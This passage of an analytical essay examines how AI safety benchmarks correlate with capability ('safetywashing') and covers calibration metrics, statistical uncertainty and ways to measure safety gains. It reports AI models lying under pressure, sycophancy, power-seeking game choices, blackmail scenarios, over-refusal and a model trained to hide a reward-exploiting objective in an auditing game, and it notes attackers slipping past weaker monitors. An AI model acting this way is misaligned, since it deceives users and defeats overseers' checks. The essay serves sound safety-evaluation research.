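Some of the high correlations are easy to explain. In MT-Bench, an AI grader compares answers in 80 conversations against standards based on human preferences, and people prefer correct, well-reasoned answers. Developers have treated such preferences as a measure of alignment, but a smarter model will usually satisfy them better even without safety research. QuALITY and GPQA are exams, included because researchers use them in experiments on supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Better models can be expected to score higher on exams, so the finding matters mainly when someone presents a higher score as progress in supervision.

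ETHICS has a similar limitation, because a model can know what people consider wrong and still do it. The tests of behavior gave different results. On the sycophancy test, more capable models repeated the user's opinions more often. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records harmful and power-seeking choices, the correlations with capability were also negative, at around −50%, although scores varied little between models. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to track capability than tests of behavior, but they warn against assuming this about any benchmark without measuring it.

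Benchmarks that sound alike can give very different results. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, and a model should say so rather than fall back on a stereotype. A companion version supplies the missing information, which makes it largely a reading test, and its capabilities correlation is 76.8%. BBQ includes this version only for comparison, yet Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

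Tests of robustness to attack split in the same way. ANLI, an older benchmark of questions that people wrote to fool the language models of the time, had an 81.5% correlation with general capability. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, an ordinary language test, and adds typos, substituted words and other tricks. Its correlation was 65.5%, but the same questions without the tricks had a correlation of 61.7%, so the tricks did little to separate the test from general capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, had a low or negative correlation in every test. Image models showed the same contrast. Accuracy on difficult natural photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to pixel changes calculated to mislead the model had a correlation of −41.8%.

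The scoring method can matter just as much. When chat models answered the TruthfulQA questions in their own words, the share of truthful answers correlated only 32.8% with capability. But a model can stay truthful by saying "I have no comment" every time. After the researchers adjusted for how many answers contained any information, the correlation rose to 72.9%.

### What a negative correlation means

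Since a higher score means a safer model, a negative correlation indicates that more capable models tended to look less safe on that test. The clearest case is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The safety score counts wrong answers, and more capable models answer more questions correctly, so their safety scores are lower.

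A benchmark that has a strong negative correlation with capability is not independent of it. WMDP's correlation with capability is about as strong as QuALITY's, but negative. But WMDP is hard to use for safetywashing, because a company that only builds a better model will lower its safety score. To raise the score, the company has to do something specific, such as removing the hazardous knowledge.

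For this reason, Ren and colleagues can describe a correlation of −49.9% as "low", even though it is further from zero than their 40% threshold. The threshold makes sense for finding benchmarks that reward capability, but it would mislead someone looking for benchmarks that measure something unrelated to capability, because those should have correlations close to zero.

Safety training can also change how a benchmark correlates with general capability. For resistance to human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models but only −31.4% among chat models. A plausible reason is that base models have not learned to refuse, so their resistance depends largely on whether they can carry out a harmful request. Chat models differ in how their developers trained them to refuse, which has less to do with general capability. A benchmark's correlation with capability therefore depends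 on which models are tested, and new training methods can change it.

### How a metric can hide capability

Two formulas can give opposite results even when the same models answer the same questions. The study's best example is *calibration*, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Calibration helps people use AI safely because they can check the answers the model is unsure about.

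One common metric is the Brier score. In a simple form, let *c* be the model's confidence in its answer, from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better. Now group the answers by confidence, and let *a* be the share of right answers in each group. The same score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = average of (c − a)² + average of a(1 − a)

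The average of (c − a)² is the *calibration error*, which is zero if confidence matches accuracy in every group. The average of a(1 − a) is called *refinement*. It shrinks as the share of right answers in each group gets close to 0 or 1, whether or not confidence matches that share, so it is very small for a model that is nearly always right.

In a hypothetical comparison, one model reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Another reports 100% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time.

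| | Modest model | Cocky model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Calibration error | (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 |
| Refinement | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The modest model is perfectly calibrated and the cocky one never expresses uncertainty, yet the cocky model has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. A third model that is 80% confident and right 70% of the time would have the same calibration error as the cocky one, 0.01, but a Brier score of 0.22. The difference between their Brier scores comes entirely from accuracy.

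According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that all *proper scoring rules*, which are scores on which forecasters do best by giving their honest probabilities, split into the same two parts. Switching from the Brier score to another proper scoring rule would therefore not solve the problem. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the formula in a form that works for any number of confidence levels.

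Ren and colleagues compared how closely the Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the Brier score's calibration part, correlate with accuracy on the same questions. Accuracy replaced the capabilities score in this test, and both metrics were oriented so that higher values meant safer. Among chat models answering MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for the calibration error. Among image models, it was 98.5% for the Brier score and 15.2% for the calibration error.

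The separation is less clear on other tests. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, calibration error's correlation with general capability reached 47.9%, above the researchers' threshold. It fell to −7.0% after they adjusted each model's confidence with temperature tuning, a standard correction. The contrast with the Brier score is still large on every test they tried.

The Brier score works well for comparing ways to calibrate a single model if they leave its accuracy unchanged, but it causes problems when used to compare a new model with an older, weaker one. The choice of metric has also mattered with newer models. In a test where models judge records of AI agents' actions, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, and 0.16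 with the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe.

### Why capability work gets the safety label

Safetywashing can happen without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues name three sources of it, and the first is *safety by association*. Readers tend to assume that a paper by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is about safety, even if the same work from another group would look like ordinary capability research.

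*Public relations* is another source. Companies that want to seem responsible, especially when regulators or the public are watching, can publish a safety score that rises with capability. Researchers have a similar incentive when they apply to funders that support safety work. They will describe their projects as safety research even when the likely results are mostly gains in capability. The study doesn't estimate how common each of these is, but all three could inflate the counts of safety papers.

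Ren and colleagues also blame "alignment theory," their term for using chains of abstract argument to decide which technical problems matter for safety. For most research areas they list arguments on both sides. For example, one could argue that robustness to attack is separate from capability, since resistance to poison does not make a person cleverer, or that a truly intelligent system would not fall for simple tricks. The measurements support the first argument for jailbreaks and the second for ANLI, and a researcher could not have predicted this from the arguments alone.

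The study is a good case for measuring, but it is weaker evidence against theory in general. It did not test whether theorists could predict the correlations in advance. A correlation also cannot show whether a benchmark captures a property that matters for safety, so someone still has to argue for that.

### Three recommendations

The study's first recommendation is that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. This takes little extra work once the benchmark has been tested on a range of models, and it would have shown people that several popular safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

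Ren and colleagues also want researchers to design benchmarks that do not track capability. Researchers could instead keep the existing benchmarks and agree to use them properly, for example by comparing safety methods only on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Early researchers on robustness to blurred and damaged images proposed metrics that adjusted for a model's general ability, but later work moved away from them. The norm has lasted better in anomaly detection. Still, once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers face strong pressure to raise their scores by any available means, so it is safer for the metric itself to control for capability, as calibration error does.

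Developers should not claim that a model is safer unless they have made differential progress, and should not use capability-driven benchmarks as evidence of such progress. As training methods change, they would need to check again how benchmark scores correlate with general capability.

Researchers can design a benchmark to separate a safety property, such as honesty, from capability. TruthfulQA rewards a model for holding correct beliefs, whereas an honest model says what it believes, even if it is mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by asking a model a factual question several times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. It also puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement for a client with something to hide. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief,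 whether or not that belief is true.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs but to lie more: training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief about a question cannot count as lying about it, and weaker models probably lack consistent beliefs more often. Even so, nobody could raise the honesty score just by training a bigger model, which was possible with TruthfulQA.

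TruthfulQA also shows why the correlations need rechecking. When it was new, larger models did worse on it because they had picked up more human misconceptions from their training data. Later, larger models reversed the trend. A researcher who measured the correlation early would have concluded that the benchmark was not vulnerable to safetywashing.

### Working on what scale will not solve

The 2024 study ends with advice on which problems to work on, inspired by computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson". Sutton observed that as computing power becomes cheaper, general methods that can use more of it overtake clever methods designed for a fixed amount. A researcher who spends years fixing a weakness in today's models may find that the next generation doesn't have it.

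Ren and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's high correlation with capabilities is a reason for safety researchers to work on something else. If the benchmark measures a real safety property that improves as models grow, capability researchers will probably improve that property anyway. Safety researchers can do more good on problems that will persist or get worse, which in the study's results included sycophancy, jailbreaks and hazardous knowledge. Capability gains that help with truthfulness can make these problems worse, so better scores on several safety benchmarks do not imply that overall risk has fallen.

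The advice also changes what counts as success. Suppose someone invents a training method that makes models harder to jailbreak and works better on larger models. Once every developer adopts it, more capable models will be harder to jailbreak, and the benchmark's capabilities correlation will be high. By the study's own standard, this would be an excellent result, because safety would improve with capability and researchers could move on to other problems. But the benchmark would be useless for showing *new* safety progress.

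## What a correlation with capability does and does not show

A capabilities correlation shows whether more capable models tend to score higher on a safety benchmark. Conclusions about which benchmarks are good or which research deserves credit require further argument, and several steps in that argument are open to objection.

### Safety that comes with capability

A model that becomes safer because it has become more capable is still safer. If the household assistant spots more scam emails because it understands text better, the household loses less money. For the adequacy gap, it makes no difference whether the improvement came from a safety team or a bigger model.

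The reply is that a safety team claiming such a gain is taking credit for something that would have happened without it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the study, adds that safety researchers may have only a small budget of computing power once AI systems automate AI research, and shouldn't spend it on making models smarter.

This reply assumes that the improvement is automatic, which a correlation can't show. One commenter on the post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models are usually newer, so their developers had more safety research to draw on. Developers who spend more on capability may also spend more on safety. In either case, safety scores would correlate strongly with capability but would stop rising if the safety teams stopped working.

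adamk accepted that the correlations do not establish a causal link and may not persist in models trained with new safety techniques. He called them a practical starting point for finding out which problems will remain as models grow, and thought they made most sense among models trained in the same way, or even from one family.

The best evidence that some of the improvement is automatic comes from the study's base models, which had not been trained to refuse. Among these models, Ren and colleagues found a capabilities correlation of 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench. Differences in safety training can't explain much of these correlations. For benchmarks where only chat models show a high correlation, shash42's explanation could still be right.

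### Noisy tests

A benchmark that scored models at random would be useless, yet its correlation with capability would be near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. Noise can also hide a close connection between what a benchmark measures and capability.

The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models, rather than from luck in the choice of questions or the grading. Random error shrinks a correlation roughly as follows:

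observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the safety test × reliability of the capabilities score)

Suppose a safety property has a true correlation of 0.8 with capability, the capabilities score has no error, and the safety test has random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured correlation depends on how much the models' true safety scores differ.

| Standard deviation of true safety scores | Reliability of the test | Observed correlation |
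|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 8 points | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 4 points | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 points | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The benchmark in the last row falls below the study's 40% line, so it looks distinct from capability even though the property it measures is closely tied to capability. This happens only when the test is very unreliable, since a true correlation of 0.8 drops below 0.4 only if the reliability is under 0.25.

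Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each test's questions in half and checking whether both halves ranked the models similarly. Reliability was at least 0.96 for every test with many questions. It was 0.70 for a test of misaligned behavior with only two scenarios, which would shrink a correlation by about 16%. These figures leave out variation between runs, because each model took each test once. Still, noise probably doesn't explain a low correlation on a long test where models' scores differ widely.

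On the forum, nostalgebraist asked why the study looked at the slope as well as the correlation, since the slope adds only information about how much models' scores vary. He thought reporting that variation directly would be clearer, and adamk agreed. If models barely differ on a benchmark, a method that targets the safety property can stand out even when the correlation with capability is high, but noise also distorts results most on those benchmarks.

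Another way to rule out noise is to check whether different tests of the same property correlate, since independent random errors would not. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the 2024 data to compare benchmarks that had seemed resistant to safetywashing. The three jailbreak tests clearly correlated with one another, while many other pairs had very low correlations. Jailbreak resistance therefore looks like a real property separate from capability. The bias tests may each measure a different kind of bias, or they may measure very little.

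Wang and colleagues found similar support in newer models. AgentHarm tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks. After adjustment for the models' general knowledge, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test. With 19 models, the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

### Strong negative correlations

WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, correlated with capability about as strongly as the reading test QuALITY, but in the opposite direction. The squared correlations were 0.77 for WMDP's biology questions and 0.79 for QuALITY, so a model's capability rank predicts its rank on either test about equally well. Yet Ren and colleagues call QuALITY highly liable to safetywashing and say tests like WMDP are generally not prone to it.

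Both descriptions are defensible, because safetywashing depends on the sign of a benchmark's correlation with capability. The size of the correlation shows whether the benchmark measures anything besides capability, and by that standard WMDP did little better than QuALITY. Among the models in the study, WMDP was close to an inverse measure of capability, with more capable models tending to score worse.

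Because the correlation is negative, a company could also mislead people by advertising a weak model's poor performance in biology as a safety feature. The score is evidence of safety work only if the model does worse on questions about weapons than equally capable models do.

The decision to reverse the marks is a value judgment. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that such judgments set safety benchmarks apart from capability benchmarks. A capability benchmark describes what a model can do, while a safety benchmark is *normative*, meaning it assesses the model against a view of what would be harmful. GPT-5 knows more chemistry than GPT-2, which makes it a better tutor, but one could judge it less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. A correlation with capability can't settle which of these uses should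 count, so it can't show on its own that a benchmark is about safety.

A benchmark can also be useful *because* it tracks capability. The argument by adamk and colleagues excludes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has crossed an ability threshold. If a company uses WMDP to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, a close correlation with capability is not a defect.

### Twenty-six related models

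The correlations for chat models come from at most 26 models, which leaves a lot of room for chance. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a correlation *r* from *n* models is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two results back. This gives an approximate 95% interval.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, was one of the study's alignment benchmarks and had a capabilities correlation of 62.1%. With 26 models, *z* is about 0.73 and the margin is 0.41, so the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.81. For CrowS-Pairs, the test of stereotypes with a correlation of 28.5%, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.61. The two benchmarks fall on opposite sides of the study's 40% line, but their intervals overlap, so their true correlations could be the same.

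With this many models, a correlation has to be above about 0.68 to be clearly over the cutoff, and about 0.01 or lower to be clearly under it. ETHICS, TruthfulQA, QuALITY, MT-Bench and GPQA are all above 0.68. AdvGLUE, Chatbot Arena, Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs fall between the two values, so they could belong on either side of the cutoff. The finding that several popular safety benchmarks track capability is therefore solid, but the claim that *about half* of the benchmarks do depends partly on these uncertain cases.

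Correlations are less reliable in smaller samples. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that with ten models, any rank correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could arise by chance. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing safe behavior and refusing harmful tasks in their first seven models, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

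The intervals are also valid only if the models are independent, and these models are not. The 2024 study's 26 models came from eight families, and models in the same family often share training data and methods. If the 26 carried only as much information as 12 independent models, the interval for Chatbot Arena would run from 0.07 to 0.88.

A model's developer seems to matter a great deal to its safety. Wang and colleagues compared seven organizations with at least three models each. After adjusting for capability, the organization that made a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding misaligned behavior and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. Within single organizations, the correlations between capability and safety were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. These are the like-for-like comparisons that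 adamk recommended, but they are also the least precise because each organization contributed only a few models.

shash42 warned that someone could make a benchmark look less dependent on capability by adding models with extra safety training to the sample. A published correlation is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the models used to calculate it.

### The dispute over alignment theory

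None of the five comments on the forum post addressed its most provocative claim, that alignment theory misleads researchers. The post limits this claim to arguments about how deep-learning systems will behave, and it credits earlier conceptual work with the useful idea of corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

*The Sweet Lesson*, a later post that cites the study, is the closest thing to a reply. It agrees that researchers should work on problems that scaling won't solve, and adds that the solutions should themselves improve with more computing power. It also says that theorists should work out what a safety method would achieve with unlimited resources, while experimenters check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a judge find the truth. Theorists can study whether honesty wins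 in an ideal version of the game, and experimenters can test whether training comes close to that ideal. Correlations among existing models can't show what a method would achieve with unlimited resources, because none of those models is anywhere near that limit.

Some abstract arguments from alignment theory also predict the link between safety and capabilities that Ren and colleagues measured. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, for example, warns that most research that helps people direct AI systems "probably also helps one make more capable AIs".

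### Results from newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The Institute had expected that more capable systems might resist attacks better even without extra defenses, but it found no strong evidence of this.

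R² is the square of the correlation, so an R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude. The study's 40% line corresponds to an R² of 0.16, and Chatbot Arena's 62.1% to 0.39. The Institute therefore found a weak relationship rather than none, which is consistent with the low correlations for jailbreaks in 2024.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. The institute's timed attacks also suggest this. A more capable model can even be easier to attack. If it can read an obscure language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot, an attacker can use that language or code to get past the monitor.

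No one seems to have published a rerun of the whole 2024 study on current models, but Wang and colleagues recalculated two relationships as they added newer models to their sample. One test used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information, and the other measured resistance to jailbreaks. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models used in education, also compares safety with general capability, though only across nine models. The intervals below use the formula given earlier, and a positive correlation means that more capable models were safer.

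| Source | Safety measure | Models | Correlation with capability | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first sample | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 21 | −0.44 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| Wang and colleagues, enlarged sample | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 40 | −0.16 | −0.45 to 0.16 |
| Wang and colleagues, first sample | Resisting jailbreaks | 21 | 0.08 | −0.36 to 0.49 |
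| Wang and colleagues, enlarged sample | Resisting jailbreaks | 41 | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.59 |
| *ELBench* | Safety and trustworthiness | 9 | −0.35 | −0.82 to 0.41 |

Both of Wang and colleagues' correlations moved toward greater safety, but the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The results still show that capability does not come close to determining safety on either test, whereas it nearly did on QuALITY and TruthfulQA. The *ELBench* figure shows little by itself, and differences between developers may again explain part of it, since general-purpose Chinese models led the safety rankings while the three American models were all in the bottom four.

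The sign of a correlation can also depend on model size. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that in base models, reasoning and truthfulness are negatively correlated below a critical scale and improve together above it. It places all the leading models above that scale. This fits the reversal on TruthfulQA and is a reason to distrust old correlations, whether positive or negative.

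### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark is the clearest attempt to design a safety measure that capability does not drive. It compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. The correlation between training compute and honesty on MASK was −0.599, with an approximate interval of −0.80 to −0.28. Models trained with more compute probably lied more, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

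Ren and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. People labeled 150 examples by hand, and their conclusions agreed with the automated scoring in 86.4% of cases. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the scoring 83.6% of the time.

The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, and none of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46%. In at least 27% of examples, Claude must therefore have either evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

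Later results suggest that honesty depends heavily on how developers train and run a model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which counts only openly honest answers, found scores of around 45% for most of the models it compared and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports raising the honesty of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote its answers, without making the model larger or training it further.

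It is less clear what a MASK score predicts in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the scores of 12 models with their success as impostors in a game of deception, and found a correlation of −0.175. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.44, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, moderately positive or zero. A model that deceives well when the rules of a game call for it may also be honest with its users.

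### Whether a test measures what it names

Psychologists call a test *construct valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. A capabilities correlation checks one part of this by showing whether a safety benchmark mostly measures capability, but a benchmark can pass that check and still measure the wrong thing.

Many benchmarks in the field have weak evidence of validity. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About half tested abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear and uncontested definition, and only half justified the claim that they measured what they were supposed to. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The review also covered capability benchmarks, so the capability scores in a correlation may have the same weaknesses as the safety scores.

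The scoring rule alone can make a test invalid. In R-Judge, models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, because it would identify every unsafe record and 52.7% of its labels would be correct. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

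Benchmarks with similar names can also measure different things. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and looked for underlying traits that would explain the scores. A single "safety" trait explained 47% of the variance between models, and three traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

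The groupings did not always follow the benchmarks' stated purposes. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but its scores were grouped with TruthfulQA's rather than with those of the main refusal tests. Models that did well on those refusal tests tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind. If safety consists of several traits, some of which conflict, there is no single answer to whether "safety" rises with capability.

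Even a valid test of refusal does not directly measure harm. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known, predefined risks and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues suggest weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request:

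calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

The paper's example is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of requests and sexual content for 5.93%. The formula therefore gives about one self-harm failure per 90,000 requests of all kinds and one sexual-content failure per 110, a difference of roughly 800 times. The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its own inputs. The calculation also ignores severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

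## Measuring safety gains with capability held fixed

To measure how much a particular piece of safety research achieved, researchers have to compare a model's safety with what it would have been without the research, at the same level of capability. A correlation across many models doesn't provide this comparison. Researchers can't observe how safe the model would have been without the research, but there are several ways to estimate it.

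### One model, with and without a safety method

The cleanest way to measure these gains is to apply a safety method to a copy of a model and test both versions. They have the same size and original training, so any difference in their scores comes from the method or from chance.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) used this design to score safety methods that AI agents invented. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in data. They worked on small open models, mostly with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip. The agents could not train a model on answers from a stronger one, so gains had to come from the method itself.

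For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score with the method − score without it) / (best possible score − score without it)

A model that goes from 40% to 85% has closed three-quarters of the gap. The researchers measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* shares and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

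To hold capability fixed, the researchers also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the original model's. This catches large losses but can miss smaller ones. For example, if the original model scores 60% and the new model 55%, each with a margin of error of 3 points, the method passes because the intervals overlap, even though the difference would be statistically significant if tested directly. The check also doesn't reject methods that make the model more capable, so some of a method's safety gain might come from capability. That is probably a minor problem after half an hour of training, but it could matter in longer runs.

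For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so part of it is probably luck.

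### Crediting only the remainder

Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for a commercial model, because they would need a copy of it without its safety training. They can instead use many existing models to estimate how much safety usually comes with capability, and give a new model credit only for what is left over. If they plot safety against capability and fit a straight line, its slope *b* is the number of safety points that usually accompany each extra point of capability. Then

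differential progress = change in safety − b × change in capability

Suppose that from one model to the next, capability rises from 60 to 80 and safety from 70 to 82. If safety usually rises by half a point for each point of capability, 10 of the 12 points gained in safety were expected, and the other 2 are differential progress.

On a test where more capable models usually do worse, a developer can make differential progress just by preventing a decline. If the slope were −0.4, the same gain in capability would normally lower the safety score by 8 points, so keeping the score at 70 would count as 8 points of differential progress.

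The remainder is often a small difference between two larger numbers, so it is sensitive to error. If the true slope in the first example could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65, the remainder could be anywhere from 5 to −1. Scatter around the line adds more error. If individual models typically fall 3 points above or below the line, the difference between two models will typically be off by about 4 points (3 × √2), which is twice the remainder in the example.

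The slope may also include the effect of past safety work, if developers did more of it on their more capable models. The remainder then measures only progress beyond the usual amount, and a field that improved safety steadily for years would seem to have achieved nothing. Fitting the line to base models, which have had no safety training, would avoid this problem, but many safety tests make little sense for a model that hasn't learned to hold a conversation or refuse a request.

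For these reasons, the method is more useful for comparing developers than for judging one new model. Wang and colleagues similarly adjusted for capability when they compared seven organizations, and large differences remained.

### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is whatever a developer gives up to make a system safer, including capability, money and speed. A safety method can impose this tax even if it leaves the model's capability scores unchanged. For example, if a company has a second AI model check every answer, users wait longer and the company pays for more computing.

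Expressing the tax as a delay can help. Suppose a safety method shortens a model's time horizon by 20%. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the developer would need about five weeks of ordinary progress to make up the loss.

The size of the tax usually depends on how much safety the developer wants. Many safeguards have stricter and looser settings, each giving a different combination of safety and usefulness, and these combinations form a trade-off curve. The table shows two invented filters that block harmful requests but sometimes block harmless ones.

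| Setting | Old filter: harmful requests blocked | Old filter: harmless requests answered | New filter: harmful requests blocked | New filter: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60% | 99% | 80% | 99% |
| Medium | 80% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Strict | 95% | 80% | 99% | 80% |

A company that changes the old filter from medium to strict blocks 95% of harmful requests instead of 80%, but it also turns away 15 more harmless requests in every 100. It could have made this change at any time, because it only moves along the old filter's tradeoff curve. If it switches to the new filter at the medium setting, it also blocks 95% of harmful requests, but turns away no more harmless ones than the old filter did at medium. That improvement takes research because it shifts the curve itself.

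A company that reports only "we now block 95% of harmful requests" could have improved its filter or only made it stricter. To find out which, testers can run the old and new versions at several settings, or compare them at settings where both let through the same share of harmless requests. Without such a comparison, a company could present stricter settings as better research.

Chen and colleagues also found this tax. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Some of these ideas made the model safer but failed the capability check. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero.

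People who want a low tax and people who want differential progress can disagree about a method that makes a model both safer and more capable. Its tax is negative, so developers will be glad to adopt it. But if it adds 10 points of capability and 6 of safety, and safety usually rises by 0.5 points for each point of capability, then 5 of the 6 safety points are expected from the capability gain and only 1 is differential progress. The extra capability may also bring new dangers. I would worry more about such a method if developers were unlikely to reach that capability soon without it.

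### Auditing games

Some safety research produces tools for finding flaws, and these are hard to test because nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real model. If a search finds nothing, the tool may have failed or there may have been nothing to find. In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. They can then compare how often investigators succeed with and without a tool.

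Anthropic ran a game of this kind in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores answers during training, even when users would not want the result. They had invented 52 biases for reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and the model learned to exploit them.

Three of the four teams found the objective. One of these three could not use sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can label, but it had the training data and could write the beginning of the model's answers. It started a "hidden" note about what the model should remember not to mention, and the model filled in the rest. The team that failed had only the access that an ordinary customer of the company's API would have.

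Researchers who already knew the objective then compared eight techniques. Searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoders worked best, but keyword searches worked only if the investigator knew what to look for. Since these researchers did know, their comparison is weaker evidence than the original game. Four teams are also too few to measure the value of a tool, since teams differ in skill and luck as well as access.

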